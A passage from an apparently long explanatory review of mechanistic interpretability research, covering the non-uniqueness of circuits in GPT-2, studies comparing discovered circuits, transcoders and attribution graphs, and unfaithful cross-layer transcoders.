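The fidelity loss is low when the kept edges can do the task with every other edge set to zero. The sparsity loss is the average of σ(*l*ₑ) over all edges, so it favours small subgraphs. The completeness loss is low when the discarded edges can't do the task, and the λs set how much each term counts. Once a first search has found a subgraph *R*, the next search adds the last term:

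*overlap loss = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges in R*

|*E*| is the total number of edges. The extra term makes it costly to keep an edge from the first subgraph, so the search uses other edges where it can.

Chen and colleagues found one subgraph with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each ranked the correct name above the other name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. On other grammar and code-completion tasks, pairs found in the same way overlapped by 5% to 11%.

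The 4.1% overlap, found with the penalty, shows how different two working subgraphs can be. Without the penalty, two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Overlap also depends on how closely a circuit must match the model, because many more circuits can choose between two names than can reproduce the model's full output. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between runs was 6.4% when circuits only had to get the task right and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

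Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. There are more than 10^1,900 ways to choose a 1,000-edge circuit from 32,491 edges. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for one name, and that we can distinguish 100 levels of preference on each prompt. With 500 prompts, there are 100^500, or 10^1,000, possible sets of results. There are far more circuits than sets of results, so some different circuits must give the same results.

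This argument makes non-uniqueness plausible but doesn't prove it for GPT-2. The edges in a transformer don't add fixed amounts, because each component's input depends on the outputs of earlier ones. With 1,000 prompts there would also be 10^2,000 possible sets of results, too many for the counting to guarantee that two circuits agree. Even when the counting does guarantee this, it has to be assumed separately that the circuits agree with the full model.

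### Does the model use both?

Chen and colleagues conclude that both subgraphs are present and active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But the search may have built a computation that the model never uses. Choosing which of 32,491 edges to keep is itself a kind of training, and setting the other edges to zero gives the remaining components inputs they would never get in the full model.

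Neither subgraph keeps working when the other is removed, whereas independent mechanisms should. When the researchers removed the first subgraph's edges, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. Removing the second instead gave 45.8%. Either each subgraph depends on the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model interferes with it. These failures aren't good evidence that either subgraph is the real mechanism, because the completeness loss used in the search favoured edges whose removal breaks the task.

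The shared edges seem to account for much of the subgraphs' accuracy. In a series of 20 searches, Chen and colleagues found only 11 edges that every subgraph contained, but those 11 alone were enough to get more than 90% of prompts right. The smallest part they found that still worked was a chain of three edges with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output.

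This head is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the three-edge chain, the head receives information about the words but none about which of them to attend to. It therefore probably attends to all of them equally, and lowers a name's score once for each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. This account is an inference from the wiring, and Chen and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, the chain does the task by counting names, using a head that lowers the correct answer's score in the full model.

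Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential, although removing them from the IOI subgraphs cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no subgraph above 80%. The search did succeed without them when all the prompts had the names in the same order, but that task is easier. If the giver always comes first, the answer is always the second name, so a circuit doesn't need to notice that a name is repeated.

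The effects of cutting these edges in the full model are also hard to explain. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. The three edges form a single chain, so cutting one should already break the chain. The second cut must lower accuracy through some other route, which the researchers did not identify.

A useful control would be to run the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for feature labels, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. If the search found accurate subgraphs there too, their accuracy would be evidence about the search, not about what the model had learned. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) warn that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" artifacts, named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead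 salmon.

Circuit researchers more often compare their circuits with random ones from the same trained model. This tests whether a search selects better edges than chance, but not whether it would find "circuits" in a network that had learned nothing.

### Circuits that look different but work alike

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C", where the letters stand for unrelated words, and has to continue with D. Some prompts used only rare words and others only common ones, but the rule for finding the answer stayed the same.

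The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used four ranges of word frequency and a mixture of all four, with three separate samples of prompts for each. This gave them 75 circuits, each of which outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

Most of the difference between circuits for different word frequencies had nothing to do with frequency, though it first looked like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits for the same frequency, found from different samples, had an average overlap of only 0.385.

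For a *transfer test*, the researchers then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added those that appeared in only one, and measured accuracy on every kind of prompt. In the 410-million-weight model, the added edges raised accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on the words they came from and by 43.4 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 2.4 points. Across the five models, the gain on other words was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the original ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialisation*, because the circuits look specialised but their extra edges help almost as much with other words.

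Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million weights. The edges common to all five were not enough, and in the largest model they recovered only 14%. This makes sense if several edges can do the same job and the search picks a different one each time, so that no single edge for that job appears in every circuit.

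Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the added edges. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the other circuits. Even so, a smaller circuit that fails on many rare words is missing something the model uses for them.

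Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models. They copied the internal activity at the last word of one prompt into another prompt, whose words had a different frequency. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, and matching the frequencies made almost no difference. The copying worked best in later layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they find it in the same way.

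Transfer tests are useful only if some circuits fail them. To check that some do, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt indicating which one applied. One rule required copying a word from the prompt, and the other required recalling a word from a memorised table. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads in the later layers, while recall depended on the MLP blocks. In all six, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as separate as these.

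The pattern in the copying task also appeared in subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". But a change in word frequency is mild compared with the changes Rai and colleagues made to their prompts. After those changes, some pairs of circuits did not transfer in either direction.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) the same. It combined different prompts with different ways of scoring edges, replacing the missing parts, measuring success and setting the size of the circuit, all taken from published work. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

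A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. It said which part of the network the circuit mostly used and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. If *pᵢ* is the share of circuits that give statement *i*, the chance that two circuits give different statements is approximately

*1 − Σ pᵢ²*

The chance that two circuits gave different statements was 73.2%. The most common of the nine statements were "early layers, distributed" (41.1% of circuits) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), which contradict each other about where the model does the task. Other differences were milder, such as "late layers, sparse" against "late layers, moderate". When only the layers were compared, the chance of a difference was 57.3%.

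The measure of success mattered most, but when two analyses used the same measure, their statements still differed in 59.4% of cases. The median overlap between circuits was 4%. The circuits also seemed to succeed on different prompts. Mahale found a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 between them, where 0 means two sets of results agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree perfectly. Mahale therefore rejected the idea that the circuits were one mechanism described in different words.

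The chance that two real researchers would disagree could be higher or lower than 73.2%. The grid gives every combination equal weight, including ones that hardly anybody would choose, and it leaves out defensible methods that the software doesn't offer.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits were largely interchangeable, while Mahale found them functionally unrelated. Much of this conflict comes from which circuits they compared.

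| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between circuits | Frequency of the words, sample of prompts | Settings of the analysis, sample of prompts |
| Search method | ACDC | Mostly gradient-based |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Accuracy of circuits alone | At least 80% of the model's, above 70 million weights | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
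| Pairs agree on whether an answer is right | 78–93% of the time, above 70 million weights | 52–92% of the time, depending on size |

Differences in size limit how much two circuits can overlap. A circuit with 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. About 18% of the pairs in Mahale's study are of this kind. Size also explains much of the contradiction between the statements "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse". All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the first statement and account for 87% of its appearances, while the second comes from small circuits.

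Both statements could describe the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit runs from early heads that detect the repeated name to late name-mover heads. A very small circuit might keep only the last steps, while a large one would include much more of the network.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of different statements fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. The 27.5% average includes the largest circuits, which never differed. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 edges, the rate was 34% to 58%, depending on size. Differences in size therefore explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

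The discovered circuits' statements also differed less often than those of random circuits of the same size, which differed in 42.3% of pairs. With 20 edges, for example, statements differed in 34% of pairs for discovered circuits and 66% for random ones. When Mahale pooled all the sizes, the random circuits' statements differed less often, but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and always gives the same statement.

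If two circuits can't do the task, a difference between them doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms for it. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges. The least accurate group, at the small end of the size range, had an accuracy of 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. The search method may have contributed to the low accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG on their larger models, it recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99% with the same number of edges.

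No circuit met the required threshold in 52.3% of the settings. This excluded 78% of the settings that judged a circuit by its sufficiency, but only 0.3% of those that used *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much the model loses when the circuit is removed. More than half of the remaining circuits had therefore passed a test of whether the model needed them, not of whether they worked alone.

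In the copying study, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. This is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because accurate circuits agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and at 95% accuracy they would agree on 90.5%. Mahale's most accurate circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below 0.05. Two circuits can therefore be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

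However, the kappa values may not be meaningful. Mahale's random seed also selected the prompts, and the paper doesn't say whether the circuits were compared on the same ones. If the tenth prompt in one run was a different sentence from the tenth prompt in another, even identical circuits would have a kappa near 0. That might also explain why kappa stayed below 0.05 among circuits with 10,000 edges, which we would expect to behave more alike.

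A researcher can test a circuit by keeping only its own edges, or by keeping every edge that leaves any of its components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser test made circuits seem much more complete. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. A researcher who used only that test might think this small core was almost the whole mechanism.

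The two subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found also overlap more by component (64.2%) than by edge (4.1%). But each subgraph uses about 70% of the model's components, so two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. Mahale's statements are even coarser, because they describe only how many components a circuit has and where most of them are. Two circuits that do the task in the same way could get different statements because one includes a few more early components.

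The copying study is better evidence about mechanisms because it used circuits that worked and tested them on each other's prompts. For what happens when people run the available tools with different settings and report the result, Mahale's study is better evidence. The problem it found remains for someone who has to rely on one report, despite the copying study's result.

### Where the variation comes from, and what reduces it

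Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of individual edges in GPT-2 small by patching them one at a time. An edge's effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

The cut-off in a circuit search can magnify this variation. Suppose the search keeps the 200 edges with the highest average scores. If the 200th and 201st edges have nearly equal scores, a slightly different set of prompts can swap them. When many edges score near the cut-off, small changes in the prompts can produce a very different circuit.

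Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new datasets from the same prompts, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Overlap was higher when the researchers generated new prompts (0.790) or paraphrased the old ones (0.799). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap reaches 0.8 in the redrawing test, which is well above the average they found.

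Changing the method had larger effects. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, one variant of EAP-IG found a circuit for the later-year task that overlapped by only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either. On IOI, the circuits from different variants had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69–82% of inputs. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, comparing circuits that perform this badly reveals little about the model's mechanism.

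Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-uniqueness. More prompts or better estimates should bring the circuits closer together if they differ because of noise, but more data of the same kind won't help us choose between two explanations that fit the model equally well. In the XOR networks, the researchers could test the possible circuits directly instead of estimating which edges mattered, so the non-uniqueness there doesn't come from noise.

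Researchers might reduce the noise by averaging the scores in a way that gives less weight to extreme values, or by reporting how often each edge appears across many runs instead of presenting a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues also suggest penalising edges whose scores vary between prompts, though they did not test this. The penalty would probably make circuits more stable, but it could also remove edges that matter on only some prompts, such as the edges that carry GPT-2 small's cues about name order.

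Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. In their results, 87–93% of the edges specific to one word frequency appeared in only one of the three samples, while 57–82% of the edges common to all five conditions appeared in all three. Discarding edges that rarely recur therefore removes much of the noise, and the edges shared by most conditions were still enough to do the task.

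An edge can recur across searches because the search method is biased towards it, not because the full model relies on it in the same way. The three-edge chain in GPT-2 came from edges that recurred across many searches, and it probably does the task by counting names. Repeating the search can't correct a bias that affects every run, so testing whether the full model also counts names requires a different method, such as changing the input to the chain's head in the full model and checking whether the answer changes as the counting rule predicts.

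It is also unclear whether the models in the copying study contain several independent routes to the same answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results directly support two other explanations, which are that the searches are noisy and that many small circuits work equally well. To show that a model has several routes, researchers would have to run targeted ablations on more than one circuit and see which can still support the behaviour.

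## Can a readable substitute for the model reach the same answer by different steps?

A readable substitute can give the same answers as the original model by different steps. Researchers have shown this in small networks whose workings they already knew. The evidence for large language models is indirect.

The circuits described so far consist of the model's own heads, MLP blocks and neurons, though they can leave out important parts or include irrelevant ones. A substitute has new parts that researchers train to imitate the original ones, so it can also contain steps that the model never takes.

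### How a transcoder works

Sparse autoencoders find features in the activity before and after an MLP block, but thousands of neurons lie in between, and the effect of one feature on another depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical researcher who finds that, on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

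A transcoder replaces the whole block with features. It takes the block's input *x* and computes

*z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)*

*output = W₂z + b₂*

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in *z* is the activation of one feature. *W₁* determines what each feature responds to, *W₂* determines what it adds to the output, and *b₁* and *b₂* are constants. Training minimises

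*‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ · (sum of the activations)*

As with a sparse autoencoder, the first term measures accuracy and the second, weighted by λ, penalises active features.

When every block has a transcoder, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by a weight. The weight measures how closely the earlier feature's output matches the pattern the later feature responds to. Because this weight is fixed, researchers can read some connections between features without choosing a prompt.

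Olah, who admits to underestimating the danger at first, points out that moving from sparse autoencoders to transcoders changed what researchers were modelling. A sparse autoencoder describes activity that the model produces, so Olah thinks its features may be awkward but won't mislead anyone. That is a little generous, because the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". A transcoder can go wrong in another way, because it stands in for a calculation and may reach the same result by different steps.

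An ordinary transcoder's steps can differ only so much from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after each step would probably be the same program.

The added risk isn't a good reason to go back to sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on a test network whose features are known. The outputs of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with those of the true features (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. But the transcoder's features were still only roughly right, even though it predicted the network's activity very accurately, with a normalised error of 0.01.

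### From features to an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. When the researchers replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model, their largest substitute predicted the same next word as the model on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts where the model was at least 80% confident.

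To study a single prompt, researchers make the substitute match the model exactly. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who apply the method to image generators, describe three changes:

- They replace each MLP block with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error on this input as a fixed correction.
- They fix each head's attention at the values it had on this input.
- They also fix the numbers by which the model divides its activity to keep it at a stable scale.

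None of these changes affects the output on the chosen input, so the exact match is automatic and is not evidence that the substitute takes the same steps as the model.

After these changes, the input to each feature is a simple sum. An *attribution graph* shows what contributes to these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's words, the active features, the corrections and the possible answers, and each arrow is a contribution. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph and then group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and another leads from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball.

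### What the graph leaves out

The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

The graph also doesn't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another, because the researchers fixed the attention in advance. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows information moving from option B to the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

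Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude has features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names suppress them. By default, a graph for a question about a famous person wouldn't show this suppression.

A reader who knows about these gaps can allow for them, but a wrong step is harder to allow for because the graph would look as complete as one with the right steps.

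### Checking the graph against the original model

Researchers test a graph by changing features and seeing how the original model responds. In the basketball example, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features made the correct answer much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other group, as one would expect if the two paths run in parallel. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72.

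*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a similar test, in which researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph primarily explains the substitute, but the answer comes from the original model. If the substitute took very different steps from the original, it would tend to predict changes that don't happen.

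These tests are easier to pass than they sound. Ameisen and colleagues say their way of changing a feature almost guarantees the direct effects shown in the graph, so the real test is the effects further along. They also tended to change whole groups of features at once, often had to push them to negative values, and usually reported the layer where the effect was largest.

In a broader test, researchers disturbed the substitute and the original model in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but became much less similar over the following layers. A graph of the substitute is therefore better evidence for a short chain of steps in the original model than for a long one.

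Mazur and colleagues used human judges who didn't know which intervention had produced each image. Some tests involved an image generator's habit of giving an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. The graph therefore helped find features that matter, but this result doesn't confirm each arrow in it.

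### An input that only the transcoder memorised

Olah built an example in which the correct steps are obvious. The network receives a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

*|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)*

The neurons give 3 and 0 when *x* is 3, and 0 and 3 when *x* is −3. A transcoder trained on random lists found almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to *p* and outputs all of *p* at once. For example, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) equals 1 on *p* and 0 on any list with only one nonzero number. The features for the first three numbers also stopped activating on *p*.

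The network has no special treatment for *p*, so someone who reads the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised *p*. The penalty on active features causes this mistake, because the correct solution needs three active features on *p* and the memorising solution needs only one. This difference matters only if *p* is common enough, and Olah found that the effect depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

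Language models memorise some of the many repeated passages in real training text. A transcoder feature that memorises a passage could therefore accurately reflect the model, but the feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Comparing responses as well as outputs

The transcoder and Olah's network give the same output on *p* but respond differently to small changes. If the first number in *p* rises slightly, only the network's first output changes, while the transcoder's memorising feature, described above, changes all three outputs by the same amount.

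The *Jacobian* is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty to training for the difference between the two tables:

*‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²*

Calculating the full tables for a large model would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead nudges the input in random directions and compares the responses, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off.

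Olah presents this as a preliminary result and describes two problems. A transcoder could reduce the penalty without learning the right steps, by using features that are barely active but have large weights. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because models probably spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features. If a feature uses ten neurons, its Jacobian might contain one large effect that matters and nine small ones that a good explanation should ignore.

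In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how well transcoders' Jacobians match those of the MLP blocks they imitate in real models. For one block in Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Nearly all of the match came from features that each closely copied a single neuron. Those features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the others together scored about 0.05.

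The features that copied neurons were also much more stable across training runs. The researchers trained two transcoders with 32,000 features each, changing only the random starting values. About 94% of these features appeared in both, compared with about 9% of the rest.

Much of what these transcoders add to the original neurons therefore seems to improve the predicted output without reflecting how the block responds to its input. But Olah would expect even a good transcoder to score below 1, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the transcoder is wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared only responses to tiny changes, and a feature could still predict the effect of a larger change.

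### Two steps that became one

A cross-layer transcoder can differ even more from the model, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests this on a hand-built network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), which is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

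The first layer has four neurons:

*e = ReLU(a − b − 1)*, *f = ReLU(b − a − 1)*

*g = ReLU(c − d − 1)*, *h = ReLU(d − c − 1)*

If *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, then *e* = 1 and *f* = 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, both are 0. *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron:

*i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)*

When both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and *i* = 1; otherwise, *i* = 0. The network compares each pair and then combines the results.

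The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty on active features, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. Four of its eight working features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly, so the transcoder had become a lookup table. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer, trained for comparison, took *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* as input and kept the two steps separate.

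In the real network, the final answer depends entirely on the comparisons of each pair. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers, the network could no longer compute the answer. But someone reading the cross-layer version would conclude that these comparisons play no part in it.

The XOR transcoder agreed with its network on every possible input and was still missing a step, so matching outputs isn't enough to show that a substitute works the same way as the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a substitute that agreed with a small language model on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why a certain circuit was missing. Output agreement alone doesn't rule out that explanation.

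### Why training favours the shortcut

Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on a feature's activation and on the length of everything it writes, taken as one long list of numbers. Suppose a first-layer feature has an activation of 1 and writes a list of length 1 to its own layer. If it also writes a list of length 1 to the second layer, the combined length is √2 (about 1.41). If a separate second-layer feature wrote that second list instead, the two lengths would total 2. With ten layers, one feature writing to all of them has a combined length of about 3.16, while the lengths for ten separate features total 10.

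In the actual formula, the penalty also flattens out as this product grows, so the extra writing adds even less to it. Some other cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so writing to more layers adds no penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders are useful because a model often carries the same information through many layers, and they can show it once. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. But it also left out something the ordinary version showed, which was Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model really does this, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

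The lookup table worked partly because the problem was small. With two pairs of inputs, four combinations make the expression true, but with 20 pairs more than a million do, and a lookup table would need a feature for each. A transcoder for a language model can't memorise every possible text, but it could still use shortcuts for common phrases.

Lange and colleagues suggest separately penalizing what a feature writes to each layer, so that one feature writing to several layers would no longer get a smaller penalty. A commenter on their work had tried this with a Qwen 3 model and found little change in how many features were active in each layer.

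### Two explanations of a software licence

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in language models. They trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the ordinary version. They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the model's answer came from the first two layers, while with ordinary ones it built up steadily across the network.

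Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but a correct cross-layer transcoder should also favour early layers. If information persists from the first layer to the last, a transcoder that shows it only once has to show it near the beginning. Different research groups also trained the Gemma transcoders, so their training methods could explain some of the difference.

The researchers then studied one prompt in detail. The MIT licence, a standard text included with many pieces of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. The two kinds of transcoder give opposite accounts of why:

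| | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main features | Forms of "sell", and present-tense verbs in lists | Forms of "sell", and the commas in this list |
| What activates them | More general features for grammar and software licences, with some direct input from the licence's words | Mostly features for individual words in the first two layers |
| Conclusion | The model uses general grammar and adds a small memorised correction | The model has memorised the sentence |

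Some independent evidence supports the grammar account. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 prompts without them. When the researchers pushed these features in the opposite direction, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The features had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features.

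These tests show that the features affect verb forms in different kinds of text, but not that the model needs them for the MIT licence, which it may have memorised so well that grammar adds nothing. There is no ground truth to decide which account is right, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be correct here and that the intermediate steps could be artefacts of the ordinary transcoders. In the abstract of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they describe the evidence from language models as preliminary.

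Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the connections across layers don't reflect the model's computation. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either, so this result doesn't settle the question.

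### Does it matter if the answers are the same?

One commenter told Lange and colleagues that an unfaithful substitute was a problem only if it made wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested giving the XOR network numbers other than 1 and −1 to see whether its answers would differ from the lookup table's. Lange agreed that this was worth trying but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching answers. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other, even though their answers always match.

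The commenter is right that this difference is harmless to someone who only wants to predict answers. It matters to anyone who wants to change the model or find out whether it reasons through a problem. For example, a person who trusted the lookup table would wrongly expect the XOR network to keep working after losing its second-layer neuron.

In practice, the answers may differ on new inputs too. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), before transcoders came into wide use. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", where the model has to choose the right closing bracket. They then simplified the information one attention head used to decide where to attend, reducing it from 32 numbers to as few as four.

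The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets, but it often made different predictions on new patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. The simplification had kept the strongest signals, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer details that the original needed for new patterns.

Friedman and colleagues saw the opposite effect with a different simplification, which made the head attend only to its top-ranked bracket instead of spreading its attention. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either less or more capable than it is.

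The researchers found a similar problem in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions usually matched the original less well on other programming languages than on Java, especially when the next word had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that copies such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on another language. But they found no clear drop in agreement on Java code nested more deeply than the training code. These experiments changed one head at a time in small models and didn't involve transcoders. In the exchange about the XOR network, Lange suggested that it might also be possible to test transcoders in real language models on unfamiliar inputs.

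## What happened when researchers tried to explain small networks completely?

Researchers who tried to explain small networks completely usually got the pieces right but had trouble working out how they fit together. The networks in this section do exact arithmetic with a limited set of inputs, so anyone can test them on every input. Méloux and colleagues listed every explanation for XOR. These networks are too big for that, but small enough to study neuron by neuron. Even so, researchers published conflicting explanations of networks trained on the same task.

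### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They were studying *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Their network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got almost all the others right.

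They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. It represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The network then combines the two inputs:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)*

Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

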